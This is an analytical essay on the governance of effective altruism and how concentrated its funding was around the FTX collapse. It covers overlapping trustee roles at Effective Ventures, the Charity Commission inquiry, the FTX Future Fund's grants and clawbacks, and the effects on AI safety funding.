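EV UK's trustees elected new trustees. If a trustee opposed a resolution, the board usually postponed it for more discussion, so it seems to have worked by consensus. In the year to June 2021, the four trustees were MacAskill, Ord, Claire Zabel and Owen Cotton-Barratt. Zabel had been a trustee since 2019 (Gledhill, 2024, *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*). Nick Beckstead and Tasha McCauley joined in July 2021, and Ord resigned in July 2022. EV US had three trustees, Beckstead, Nicole Ross and Rebecca Kagan, according to tax filings published by ProPublica.

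| Person | Post at EV or its projects | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | Trustee of EV UK; director of Forethought, an EV project that promotes longtermist research | Unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund |
| Toby Ord | Trustee of EV UK until July 2022 | Researcher at Oxford; founder of Giving What We Can |
| Nick Beckstead | Trustee of both EV UK and EV US | Chief executive of the FTX Foundation; previously at Open Philanthropy |
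| Claire Zabel | Trustee of EV UK | Grantmaker at Open Philanthropy |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Trustee of EV UK | Worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Tasha McCauley | Trustee of EV UK | Board member of the AI company OpenAI |
| Nicole Ross | Trustee of EV US and its paid programme manager | Previously at Open Philanthropy |
| Rebecca Kagan | Trustee of EV US | Some pay from a related organisation |
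| Max Dalton | Executive director of CEA; president of EV US | |
| Julia Wise | Community liaison at CEA | Board member of GiveWell |
| Holden Karnofsky | None | Co-founder of GiveWell; head of Open Philanthropy |

Several people in the table worked on both sides of a grant. Beckstead was the investigator for a $2.5 million grant to CEA in March 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — General Support (2017)* (2017). Four years later he became a trustee of EV, the charity that housed CEA, while Zabel, who was already a trustee, made grants for Open Philanthropy. Pfeffer and Salancik described inviting a supplier onto the board as an ordinary way to manage dependence, so these overlaps do not prove that Open Philanthropy ran EV through them. But few of the people discussing a grant could consider it only from the charity's point of view.

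The FTX ties were similar. EV UK disclosed that it had received £1,478,708 from the FTX Foundation in the year to June 2022, while one of its trustees (Beckstead) was the foundation's chief executive. The disclosure did not mention MacAskill's role at the Future Fund, perhaps because accounting rules on related parties mainly cover people who control or manage an organisation, and he was an unpaid adviser.

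MacAskill also belonged to EV's senior management team, as director of Forethought, and was a trustee on the board that supervised that team. Ross was in a similar position at EV US.

GiveWell was largely outside this structure. It had its own board and staff, and Hassenfeld, a founder, held no post at EV. But Wise sat on GiveWell's board while working for CEA, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (October 2022), and Karnofsky had built GiveWell before he ran the grantmaker that EV depended on.

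### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, carried out the main official examination of these overlaps. On 19 November 2022 EV UK reported the FTX bankruptcy to the Commission as a serious incident. Its trustees disclosed that the charity held £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX or its affiliates, and that two trustees had FTX connections. On 2 December they added that they had excluded both from discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. That left three active trustees at EV UK. Beckstead's exclusion left two at EV US, one of whom was an employee.

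The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December and published the results in May 2024. Such inquiries carry legal powers to demand documents and information, which the Commission used several times on the trustees and on third parties. According to the Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), the inquiry covered the risk to the charity's assets, whether the trustees were meeting their legal duty to protect those assets, and how the trustees governed the charity, including their relationships with funders and their handling of conflicts of interest.

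The Commission found that the two trustees' FTX posts had made it unclear when they were acting for EV UK and when for the FTX Foundation. EV UK's governing document explained how to manage conflicts of interest, but trustees and staff had no formal training in recognising or reporting them. Until October 2022, a month before the collapse, new trustees did not have to disclose potential conflicts when they joined the board. The Commission judged that this had exposed the charity to risk, but said that no problem had arisen in practice. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX Foundation's money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

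The Commission found that EV UK had financial policies but had not followed them or reviewed them regularly as its income grew. EV UK had no dedicated finance team until 2022. That year, some EV projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid.

In February 2023 the trustees reported a second matter, a safeguarding incident involving a trustee that had happened before that person joined the board. They investigated and found no wider pattern in the charity, and the person resigned. The Commission thought the trustees' revised safeguarding policies could be more robust and gave them formal advice in January 2024, the only corrective step it took in the inquiry.

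The Commission concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after the collapse. They had set the FTX money aside, taken independent legal advice and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency. This clearance protects an organisation against money-laundering charges if the property it is handling turns out to be criminal. The trustees later returned about $4.2 million under a settlement.

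The inquiry is good evidence on the points it covered, because the Commission could compel people to answer and had no stake in the movement's reputation. The finding on conflicts is a little weaker than it sounds, because a charity that doesn't ask its trustees to declare their interests has fewer documents that would show a mishandled conflict. The inquiry also concerned only one charity. The Commission had no authority over EV US, and it examined whether trustees had met their legal duties. The law does not forbid the same small group from serving on a movement's boards, running its projects and making its grants.

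### MacAskill's map of power

After the collapse, many supporters were unsure who had been making the movement's decisions. In mid-2023, MacAskill argued in *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* that effective altruism was partly centralised, but less so than people often thought.

He listed the centralised features first. Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money for building the movement, and EV housed most of that work. The senior figures talked to each other fairly regularly. He named 17 of them, including himself, and noted that all had held posts at Open Philanthropy or senior posts at EV. Most years about 30 senior people also met at an invitation-only event run by CEA, called the Leaders' Forum and later the Coordination Forum. People planning a major project usually asked many others for comments first, and were expected to drop it if most thought it harmful.

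At least nine of the 17 had been trustees of EV UK or EV US by the time he wrote. He compiled the list himself, though, and said it was vague who counted as senior. It leaves out Hassenfeld, as well as Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune paid for most of the others' work. It is best read as a list of the people who ran the movement's shared institutions.

On the other side, he pointed out that nobody owned effective altruism. No one had a trademark on the name, so anyone could use it for a project, and anyone could call themselves a member. CEA had publicly denied having or wanting control over the community. The movement's organisations made their own plans, and many had no connection with EV. Nobody had a role like chief executive of the whole movement. He thought "do-ocracy" described it best, meaning that whoever takes on a task decides how to do it, while taking care not to harm others.

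One consequence, he wrote, was that when something went wrong there was often "no one who was formally responsible". He was nervous about writing this because he expected readers to think the leaders were disowning blame. He explained the disagreement by separating several senses of responsibility, using the example of a child drowning in a pond. A lifeguard has formal responsibility because they agreed to do the job. A passer-by who could help has a weaker responsibility. Someone who wades in and gets in the way of other rescuers takes on a duty much closer to the lifeguard's, which he called blocking responsibility. He suspected that organisations such as CEA saw themselves as passers-by trying to help, while onlookers thought they had taken charge of the problem or were keeping others away.

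The onlookers had a reasonable case by MacAskill's own definitions. CEA had the movement's name, main conferences and main forum. A newcomer who wanted to start a rival conference would have had to compete with all of these, and most would probably assume that someone was already handling it. MacAskill conceded that this assumption was often wrong.

His best counterexample is the Global Challenges Project. Emma Abele and James Aung thought CEA was supporting some student groups badly, so they set up their own organisation to support them. Probably Good began as a partial competitor to 80,000 Hours, which encouraged it. These cases show that insiders tolerated and even welcomed competition. But Open Philanthropy funded both newcomers, so a challenger to one central institution might need the approval of another.

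### Critics of the map

Critics accepted most of MacAskill's facts but argued that he had shown only that nobody legally controlled the movement, when the important question was who had power in practice. In their view, if one funder supplies most of the money and a few dozen people meet privately under the title of leaders, outsiders can fairly conclude that those people are in charge, even if the meeting is renamed. They saw effective altruism as much more centralised than environmentalism or feminism, which have no dominant funder and no single organisation running their conferences.

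Critics made this complaint before the FTX collapse. In October 2022 MIT Technology Review described effective altruism as "consolidating decision-making among a small set of technocrats", and named MacAskill, Ord, Karnofsky and Moskovitz as early players who were still leaders. Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk at Cambridge, said in the article that a few key funders selected for ideas close to their own, consciously or not, and that people had to speak the funders' language to rise. This was the judgement of a critic within the field, not a measurement, but the influence he described could operate without orders or written records.

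The argument resumed over EV US. In April 2023 EV announced in *Updates to the Effective Ventures US board* that Kagan had resigned and that Zach Robinson and Eli Rose had joined. Readers pointed out that all four trustees were now current or former employees of Open Philanthropy. One called this a "conflict of interest nightmare". Another replied that trustee work is unpleasant and usually unpaid, and thanked the trustees for taking it on. The two comments are compatible, since a shortage of willing volunteers is one reason small groups fill every seat, as Michels would have expected.

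Defenders of the map answered that money is only one kind of power, that dozens of small organisations wrote their own strategies, and that Open Philanthropy did not threaten to cut off grantees whose choices it disliked. That may well be true, but on Pfeffer and Salancik's theory a funder seldom needs to threaten grantees, because they anticipate what it wants.

The critics also complained that hardly any effective altruist organisation was democratic, though Effective Altruism Norway was an exception. Its members pay a yearly fee and meet in a general assembly, which elects the board, approves the accounts and can change the statutes. Around 2018 to 2021, however, the fees roughly covered the cost of the assembly itself. Most of the group's funding was a grant from CEA, over which the members had no vote.

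Anyone could join effective altruism, argue against its leaders or start something small under its name without permission. But paying salaries or hiring a large conference hall usually meant winning over someone from a circle of perhaps 30 people. The circle was also nearly closed at the top, because EV UK's trustees chose their fellow trustees and supporters had no formal way to remove a trustee.

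### Whether MacAskill was a charismatic leader

In the 2023 post, MacAskill wrote that he had never seen himself as effective altruism's leader or its face, that the movement had always had many well-known advocates, and that journalists had an incentive to exaggerate the importance of the people they interviewed. He planned to leave EV UK's board after 11 years and, for the time being, to stop giving the opening and closing talks at the movement's main conferences.

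MacAskill's denial is not decisive, because Weber defined charismatic authority by what followers believe. There is good evidence that many people saw MacAskill this way. In August 2022 *Time* put him on its cover and *The New Yorker* profiled him at length, and two months later *MIT Technology Review* called him one of the movement's founding fathers. He said he had not understood how widely people treated him as the spokesperson until his book *What We Owe the Future* came out that summer, and that coverage of the book had made this worse.

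Freeman argued that the press creates a movement's stars when the movement refuses to choose any. In MacAskill's case, a charity within the movement helped. Publishing and marketing *What We Owe the Future* was a stated objective of Forethought, the Effective Ventures project that he directed. Forethought spent £3.9 million in the year to June 2022, up from £0.6 million the year before. Of the £3.9 million, £1.66 million went on marketing, but Effective Ventures did not publish how much of that was for the book. The trustees were open about the aim and reported afterwards that the book had sold well and spread the movement's ideas. But a charity that pays for a large campaign for one person's book can expect the public to see that person as its leader.

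It is harder to tell whether supporters obeyed MacAskill or only admired him. In a footnote to the 2023 post, he distinguished three reasons for doing what another person wants: authority, when a person fears the consequences of refusing; deference, when they trust the other's judgement without knowing the reasons; and persuasion, when they find the reasons convincing. He thought effective altruists very rarely acted on authority but fairly often chose what to work on partly out of deference, and he wanted less deference of this kind.

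Deference in the movement was close to what Weber meant by charismatic authority, though in MacAskill's account people deferred to a group of better-informed people, not to him alone. Other features fit Weber's description poorly. Open Philanthropy and GiveWell had salaries, job titles and written methods, and MacAskill ran neither. He could not dismiss Karnofsky, and he held one of the five votes on EV UK's board when FTX fell. He had considerable personal authority over newcomers and the press, but much less over the people who controlled the budgets.

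### What the records leave out

The clearest evidence of someone influencing an institution without holding a post there comes from 2019, when CEA was looking for a new executive director. Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy, advised the search committee at length and had a say in whom it recommended to the trustees, as CEA wrote at the time. He was not a trustee, so his part in the appointment can't be seen from the charity's list of officers. Outsiders can't tell how often this happened, because people usually don't publish the advice they receive.

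Board disagreements are also hard to see. EV's auditor read the minutes of its board meetings, but the public could not, and a board that postpones contested resolutions will rarely record a split vote. Kagan's resignation is one of the few signs of a serious dispute. The announcement attributed it to her disagreement with the EV boards' strategy and approach over the previous few months, without explaining what the disagreement was.

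Board lists can also exaggerate a person's power. The EV trustees divided their attention among about a dozen projects, so each project got less supervision than an ordinary charity gets from its board. The directors of CEA and 80,000 Hours made most of the decisions that supporters noticed, such as whom to market to. The seven trustees were formally responsible for everything EV's projects did, but in the year before the collapse they probably did not know about much of it.

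## Donors: how concentrated the money was before the collapse

From 2019 until FTX collapsed, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave more than half of the money that effective altruists counted as part of their movement. They gave mainly through Good Ventures, on Open Philanthropy's advice. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on whose gifts count as effective altruist and when multi-year grants are counted.

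### Giving before FTX

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) gives the most detailed early estimate, a total of $416 million for 2019. About $260 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, a figure averaged over 2017 to 2019 because Open Philanthropy often makes grants lasting three years or more and records the whole sum in the first year. GiveWell's other donors gave about $80 million to the charities it recommended, and GiveWell thought it had missed another $20 million. The remaining $56 million or so is mostly guesswork, based on a tally of medium-sized donors.

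80,000 Hours counted only donors who gave explicitly as effective altruists, which excluded the Gates Foundation. Including all cost-effective spending on global health would have added billions of dollars and made Moskovitz and Tuna look like minor donors. But the narrow count is more useful for judging dependence, because a malaria charity can hope for money from governments or the Gates Foundation, while hardly anyone outside effective altruism would pay for the movement's student groups.

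Some causes already depended on a few donors much more than others in 2019. Global health received 44 per cent of the money and had the most donors. Longtermist causes and movement building received about $120 million, of which 80,000 Hours estimated that only $30 million came from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and Tuna, through Open Philanthropy, therefore supplied roughly three-quarters.

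By 2021 the totals were much higher. Open Philanthropy recommended over $400 million in grants that year, as Karnofsky and Berger (2022) reported in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*. GiveWell raised $595 million, twice as much as the year before. Open Philanthropy had promised $300 million of this for GiveWell's recommendations, up from $100 million in 2020, according to a statement quoted in *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants*, so adding the two organisations' totals would count that money twice. GiveWell's other donors gave the remaining $295 million or so. Although this was far more than they gave in 2020, Open Philanthropy's share of GiveWell's funds rose from about a third to about a half.

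The yearly totals in *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) differ from those in an earlier spreadsheet that *Time* magazine had used. Jacco explains that the new count adjusts for inflation, subtracts grants shared by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell from Open Philanthropy's total instead of GiveWell's, and includes grants in areas such as criminal justice that the earlier compiler had dropped. A reader objected that both counts start from a list of funders and might miss most of the money reaching effective altruist charities. Adding up each charity's accounts would settle this, but the earlier compiler looked into doing so and found the data much harder to get than expected.

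### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund at the end of February 2022. Nick Beckstead ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and William MacAskill, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry. They planned to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year, and possibly as much as $1 billion.

Five people could not investigate that many grants in the usual way, so they set out to test faster methods. One was regranting, in which the Future Fund gave 21 people outside its staff their own budgets, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, to spend within about six months. By April it had more than 100 regranters and over 60 others who could recommend grants but had no budget. Staff checked each proposal for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and usually decided within 72 hours. The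 fund paid regranters based on how much they gave and how good their grants were.

The fund did not publish a list of regranters. Supporters of this policy said a public list would expose regranters to flattery and to pitches designed to please them, and one former grantmaker had reportedly moved on partly because of this. Others worried about nepotism and weak accountability. Freeman's complaint about informal groups applies here too, since an applicant without friends in the movement had no way of knowing whom to approach.

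The fund also held a three-week open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications. Staff funded 69 of them, about 4 per cent. They judged the result somewhat worse than they had hoped and thought their other work produced more than twice as much value for the time it took. They also made large grants to projects they already knew about. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reports the totals to the end of June.

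| Who chose | Grants and investments | Value | Of which AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranters | 168 | $31 million | $11 million |
| Staff, from the open call | 69 | $27 million | $5 million |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25 | $73 million | $5 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | $20 million |

(The columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The fund's regranters made nearly two-thirds of its grants but gave out less than a quarter of the money. AI received 15 per cent of the total. Regranters put more than a third of their money into AI, while staff put in about 7 per cent of the money they granted on their own initiative, so outside grantmakers did lead the fund to different choices. But regranters and staff were all spending Bankman-Fried's money, and they would all have to stop at once if he stopped paying.

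Published totals for the FTX Future Fund range from about $100 million to $210 million. The highest comes from ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022), which adds over $160 million committed by staff by 1 September to over $50 million committed by regranters. This probably counts the regranters' grants twice. By the end of June the fund had committed $132 million and expected to make another $25 million of grants soon, for a total close to $160 million. If the $160 million excluded regranting, staff would have had to commit about $60 million more in two months, with no open call running. The EA Forum's figure of around $100 million looks like a loose rounding of the June total.

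The best estimate is therefore that the fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022. That total includes some investments, and it is more than recipients received, because the fund counted grants when it promised them and FTX failed before paying them all.

### AI safety

80,000 Hours estimated that the movement spent $40 million on AI safety in 2019, a tenth of its total spending, but did not break the figure down by donor. If Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding matched its share of longtermist funding generally, it supplied around $30 million.

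The grant lists of the two main funders allow a closer estimate for 2022. Open Philanthropy's database contains about $60 million of grants for "potential risks from advanced AI" dated between January and October. Three grants make up nearly two-thirds of this: $14.5 million for a group of projects on aligning deep learning systems, $13.3 million to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for research on AI trends, and $10.7 million to the safety laboratory Redwood Research. The FTX Future Fund's public lists contain about $32 million for AI safety up to August. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and a few smaller funds probably added about $10 million. On these figures, Open Philanthropy supplied 59 per cent of AI safety funding, FTX 31 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent.

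In August 2022, the public records understated Open Philanthropy's giving to longtermist causes. They listed $97 million from FTX and only $42.5 million from Open Philanthropy, which published its grants months after making them. Open Philanthropy's downloadable file also kept only one label per grant, and it listed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology grant under "longtermism" instead of AI. Counting only grants labelled AI gave Open Philanthropy less than $2 million for the year so far, a tenth of FTX's figure for AI.

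These shares cover only philanthropy, so they leave out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, government research funding, and FTX's investment in Anthropic. One exceptional gift would also change a year's shares a great deal. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other risks to humanity, received cryptocurrency valued at $665 million, more than Open Philanthropy gave to all its causes that year.

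### The effective number of funders

Counting funders makes a movement's income look more diverse than it is, because a donor of $5,000 counts as much as Good Ventures. The effective number of funders corrects for this. It is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares of the money. If one funder gives 70 per cent and three others give 10 per cent each, the squared shares add up to 0.52 (0.49 plus three times 0.01), so the effective number is about 1.9. The money is about as concentrated as if two funders gave equally.

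Estimating the real shares requires some assumptions, because GiveWell's other donors are thousands of people and nobody has published the size of each gift. The effective number of donors is lowest if GiveWell's other donors are counted as one funder and the remaining donors as another, and highest if both groups are counted as many tiny donors, whose squared shares are close to zero.

| | Open Philanthropy | FTX | GiveWell's other donors | Everyone else | Effective number of funders |
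|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All causes, 2019 (about $416 million) | 63% | 0 | 24% | 13% | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| All causes, 2021 (about $750 million) | 53% | 1% or less | 39% | 7% | 2.3 to 3.5 |
| All causes, 2022 (about $1.17 billion) | 56% | 14% | 26% | 5% | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| AI safety, 2022 (about $100 million) | 59% | 31% | none | 10% | 2.2 |

The 2022 figure for Open Philanthropy is the "over $650 million" that Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. It covers the whole year, including the seven weeks after FTX failed. The table assumes that GiveWell's other donors gave about $300 million in 2022, the yearly rate that Jacco took from GiveWell's reports, and that everyone else gave as much as in 2019. The 2021 row probably understates giving by Open Philanthropy, which seems to have recorded part of its $300 million for GiveWell in 2022.

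Funding for movement-building was more concentrated than funding for the movement as a whole. Open Philanthropy's database lists about $57 million in grants for growing the effective altruism community between January and October 2022, and the Future Fund had committed $34 million to its own "effective altruism" category by the end of June. Leaving out small donors, the effective number of donors was about 1.9, the same as in the worked example. Money for the conferences, student groups and career advice that people relied on to join the movement came almost entirely from two fortunes.

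Measured by the effective number of funders, Bankman-Fried's gifts made AI safety much less dependent on a single donor in 2022. Without them, the number would have been about 1.3. But the measure doesn't account for whether a donor will still be there next year. It also treats funders as independent, and Open Philanthropy and FTX's Future Fund were closely connected. Beckstead had worked at Open Philanthropy before running the Future Fund, whose staff thanked colleagues at Open Philanthropy for their help. Both funders' money also depended on the prices of technology shares or cryptocurrencies. When these fell in 2022, Open Philanthropy's available capital shrank too.

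### MacAskill's post of May 2022

Yearly grants understate how much the movement's plans depended on Bankman-Fried, because people expected him to give far more later. In July 2021, 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes. It attributed $22.5 billion to Good Ventures, $16.5 billion to Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, and about $7 billion to everyone else. The FTX founders were then giving only millions of dollars a year, and most of their wealth was in shares they could not sell in bulk without crashing the price. 80,000 Hours warned that FTX's value "could easily fall 80%" if the market crashed or a competitor displaced it. It also advised individual donors to invest in assets unlike those the movement already depended on.

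In *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) asked how the movement should adapt to so much money. He recalled that CEA started in the basement of an Oxford estate agent's and could pay its first staff only because he lent it £7,000, his life savings. He put Bankman-Fried's net worth at $24 billion and wrote that Bankman-Fried intended to give away essentially all of it, but cautioned that cryptocurrency holdings were volatile and hard to value.

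Before FTX, MacAskill did not know whether Moskovitz and Tuna's support was a fluke. If they had lost interest, or if Facebook's shares had collapsed, the movement's prospects would have been much worse. Bankman-Fried's success, along with several other rich sympathisers, convinced him that more large donors were likely. He expected funding to grow but noted that it could still fall a lot, "especially if FTX crashes".

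Most of his warnings were about what the money might do to the movement. Extravagant spending could put off people with serious moral motives. People might come to believe whatever helped them win grants. Weak projects might continue when they should close, and applicants might resent being turned down. He praised Bankman-Fried for being vegan and driving a Corolla, and he advised funders to keep their standards high and people starting projects to consult others first. But he thought the movement was more likely to fail through too little ambition than through waste, and called for "judicious ambition".

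Two pieces of MacAskill's advice look worse after the collapse. He wrote that the movement should prepare particularly for a large increase in funding, because it could do more good in that case. That is a sensible reason to develop bigger projects, but it gives a charity no reason to build a reserve. He also described the Future Fund's regranting as a way to diversify funding. Regranting did let people with unusual ideas approach many grantmakers, but the money still came from one man. MacAskill was on the fund's team when he wrote this, which may have made it harder for him to see the fund as a risk.

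One reader replied that the movement's wealth and reputation were "ultimately borrowed". The reader argued that Moskovitz, Tuna, Bankman-Fried and Tallinn could take their money back if they disliked how people used it, and that much of what they had pledged might never arrive. The reader expected donors to withdraw out of disappointment, and does not seem to have considered that one of them might not have the money.

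### Whether a few donors were bound to dominate

Wealth is so unequal that a few people would probably dominate the funding of any movement that rich people join. By 2021, members of Giving What We Can had pledged about $2.3 billion over their lifetimes. 80,000 Hours assumed that 80 per cent of this would never be donated, which left about $0.5 billion from thousands of people. It expected forty-five times as much from Moskovitz and Tuna. MacAskill calculated that even if Bankman-Fried were the only one of the 7,000 members who ever gave anything, the average pledge would still have been worth $2 million, about thirty times what Toby Ord had once estimated.

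Large donors can also act faster. The Future Fund committed $132 million in its first four months, while GiveWell's other donors took from 2015 to 2019 to raise their yearly giving from about $40 million to $80 million. A more diverse set of funders is not always worth the loss in funding. If effective altruists had turned away Moskovitz and Tuna in 2019, their effective number of funders might well have gone up, but total giving would have dropped from $416 million to about $156 million.

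These are good reasons to accept large gifts, and critics of concentration rarely answer them, but they do not show that charities had to be so exposed to a donor's failure. A charity can hold a year's spending in reserve, refuse to spend a grant before it arrives, or ask for several years' money in advance. The average share also understates how much some recipients depended on FTX. It supplied 31 per cent of AI safety philanthropy in 2022, but a researcher living on a single regrant relied on it for their whole income. Of the Future Fund's 262 grants, 119 were for less than $50,000, and many of those went to individuals or new projects, which seldom have reserves or a second funder.

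GiveWell is the main evidence that effective altruism could have had a broader base. By 2021, its donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna were giving nearly $300 million a year, almost twice as much as the Future Fund had committed by September 2022. Some of them were also rich, but none mattered as much as Moskovitz and Tuna. GiveWell could win them over because it estimates how many lives a donation to a malaria charity is likely to save. An AI safety laboratory could not offer a similar estimate to someone with $500 to give. It could try to persuade more foundations, governments or rich individuals, but few of them were interested in 2022.

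## What the loss of FTX money did to grantees and to AI safety work

Within a week in November 2022, charities, laboratories and individual researchers lost a donor whose fund had committed about $160 million since February. The loss had nothing to do with their own performance, so it tests their dependence on a donor roughly as sudden deaths tested Norwegian firms' dependence on their owners. The test is less clean because the movement's other main donor also lost much of his wealth that year, and FTX's administrators wanted some recipients to return money.

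### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

Grantees could lose money FTX had promised, lose money they already had, or find the remaining funders harder to persuade. Many were affected in more than one of these ways.

When the Future Fund's staff resigned, they warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Nobody seems to have published a full list of which ones FTX paid, but both the promised and paid amounts are known for ProPublica, an investigative newsroom outside effective altruism. A foundation run by Bankman-Fried and his brother had promised it $5 million over three years and had paid $1.6 million by December 2022, when ProPublica said it would return the money, according to PYMNTS's *Nonprofit Newsroom ProPublica to Return Grant From Bankman-Fried Foundation*. ProPublica had many other donors and carried on, but a researcher who had left a job to live on a single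 regrant was in a much worse position.

Grantees risked losing money they had already received. When an insolvent company gives money away, it leaves less for the people it owes, so American law lets the administrators of its bankruptcy estate seek the money's return, which is known as a clawback. Recipients usually cannot keep a gift just because they accepted it in good faith. A supplier who sold FTX computers in good faith had provided equal value and could normally keep the payment, but a charity had given FTX nothing that its creditors could use. Federal law covers payments made up to two years before the bankruptcy filing, and state laws typically cover four. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants were recent enough to be subject to these laws. The estate had two years after the filing to sue, which left grantees uncertain until November 2024.

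In practice, whether a grant was worth suing over depended heavily on its size. The estate's senior lawyers charged around $2,000 an hour, so 25 hours of their time would cost as much as a $50,000 grant. In late 2023 the estate told the bankruptcy court that suing many of the smaller recipients would be uneconomical. Oliver Habryka, who runs the AI safety organisation Lightcone Infrastructure, pointed other grantees to this filing because it was one of the few signs of how the estate would treat them. The filing also suggested that people who had received FTX money through another charity might have extra defences. By then, small grantees had gone a year without knowing whether they could safely spend the money.

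An invented example shows how losing FTX money could shorten an organisation's runway, the time it can operate on the cash it holds. Suppose a laboratory has $1.2 million in cash and a promise of another $1.2 million, and spends $200,000 a month. Its director plans on 12 months. If the promise turns out to be worthless, the laboratory has 6 months. If it must also return $400,000 of its cash, it has 4. A cautious director would plan on 4 months from the start, because the laboratory can't safely spend the $400,000 until the estate decides whether to reclaim it.

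Cutting costs helps, but staff contracts and office leases slow the cuts. If the same laboratory takes a month to halve its spending, it has $600,000 left at the end of that month, enough for six more months. A new funder may take several months to assess an application, so the laboratory has time for perhaps one refusal.

### The fall in Moskovitz and Tuna's wealth

Most of these grantees turned to Open Philanthropy, whose resources had shrunk. Meta, which owns Facebook, lost about 64 per cent of its share price over 2022, and Moskovitz still held a lot of its stock. Berger (2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half in 2022 and had recovered about half of that loss by March 2024.

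Outsiders had little idea how much money was left. *Overall Open Philanthropy funding* includes a November 2022 comment by Moskovitz that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was close, except that it left out about $3 billion already in foundations, and that Forbes's estimate was only about half of Bloomberg's. Charities planning their budgets around Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, could therefore find two respectable but very different estimates of his wealth.

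Meta's shares had more than regained their losses by March 2024, yet Open Philanthropy's assets were still about 25 per cent below their level at the end of 2021. Moskovitz had been gradually selling Meta stock to spread his risk, so he presumably gained less from the rebound than if he had kept it. Open Philanthropy had also spent some of the money on grants. Berger stressed that Meta's stock accounted for much of the volatility, but by no means all.

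The fall affected causes that FTX had hardly funded. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2022 but gave $350 million. It later cut the figure to $100 million a year, the same as in 2020. It also roughly doubled its standard for global health grants, so that each dollar had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

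Berger had two reasons for cutting GiveWell's share in particular. GiveWell's charities are all about equally cost-effective and close to the minimum standard, so raising the standard slightly rules out many of them at once. GiveWell had also been good at finding other large donors. The second reason in effect penalized diversifying, since the charity evaluator that depended least on Open Philanthropy lost the most. But giving less to groups that can raise money elsewhere is also a reasonable way to spend scarce money, and GiveWell could cope better than an AI safety laboratory could have.

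### How Open Philanthropy raised its standard

In November 2022, Karnofsky paused most new longtermist grants, including those for AI safety, while he worked out how selective Open Philanthropy now had to be. He had hoped this would take about a month, but the pause lasted about seven weeks. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains what replaced it.

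Staff had ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funds, by asking which of any two grants they would make if they could make only one. Karnofsky then estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if its longtermist money was to last between 20 and 50 years. At a return of 5 per cent after inflation, spending 8 per cent of the starting capital every year would exhaust it in about 20 years, and spending 5.5 per cent would do so in about 50. He compared the spending limit with the ranking and chose a cut-off, with what he called "a heavy dose of intuition".

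About 40 per cent of the money from those 18 months would have qualified outright under the new standard. Another 30 per cent or so would have qualified on conditions, such as taking little staff time to investigate. Karnofsky thought 55 per cent was a fair overall estimate. He did not mean that the other 45 per cent had been mistakes, and he expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise. The standard had risen because FTX's former grantees were now applying for the same money and the field was growing. An organisation that had never received FTX money could therefore lose its grant because of the collapse. Karnofsky expected to end more grants than usual and said he would try to give organisations time to adjust.

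Some supporters thought this was the wrong response, at least for the first year. They argued that the ideas and people were the same and only the money had gone, so each remaining dollar should do unusually much good. They added that FTX's staff had already vetted the projects, and that it made little sense to let good ones close if Open Philanthropy expected new large donors to appear later. Others replied that the Future Fund had approved grants quickly and in bulk, so some were probably poor. For those, they preferred exit grants of about three months to give people time to find other work.

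Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy explained in 2024 that staff had once expected the Future Fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, a forecast he called very wrong in hindsight. The fund's collapse cut the money they expected for preventing global catastrophes by more than half. Open Philanthropy usually assumes that the good done by spending in a field grows with the logarithm of the total, which makes the value of an extra dollar inversely proportional to the total. Halving the total therefore doubles the value of the next dollar. This was a reason to give the area more money, and Open Philanthropy decided to aim to double its spending there over a few years. It also kept its higher standard for grants, partly to avoid the carelessness Berger associated with the FTX period.

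The extra money was slow to arrive. In 2023 Open Philanthropy mostly hired staff to make the grants, and its giving on catastrophic risks did not increase much. FTX's collapse left AI safety more dependent on its other main donor, Open Philanthropy. If Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants had stayed at their 2022 level and FTX's had disappeared, philanthropic funding for the field would have fallen by nearly a third, and Open Philanthropy's share of it would have risen from 59 per cent to about 86 per cent.

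### Effective Ventures

EV is the best-documented grantee, because it had to answer to a regulator, a bankruptcy court and its own supporters. The head of EV US later acknowledged that in 2022 some EV projects spent money in anticipation of grants that the FTX Foundation had promised but not paid. EV covered this spending from its unrestricted money, which nobody had assigned to those projects. It also had no clear procedure for when a project ran out of money.

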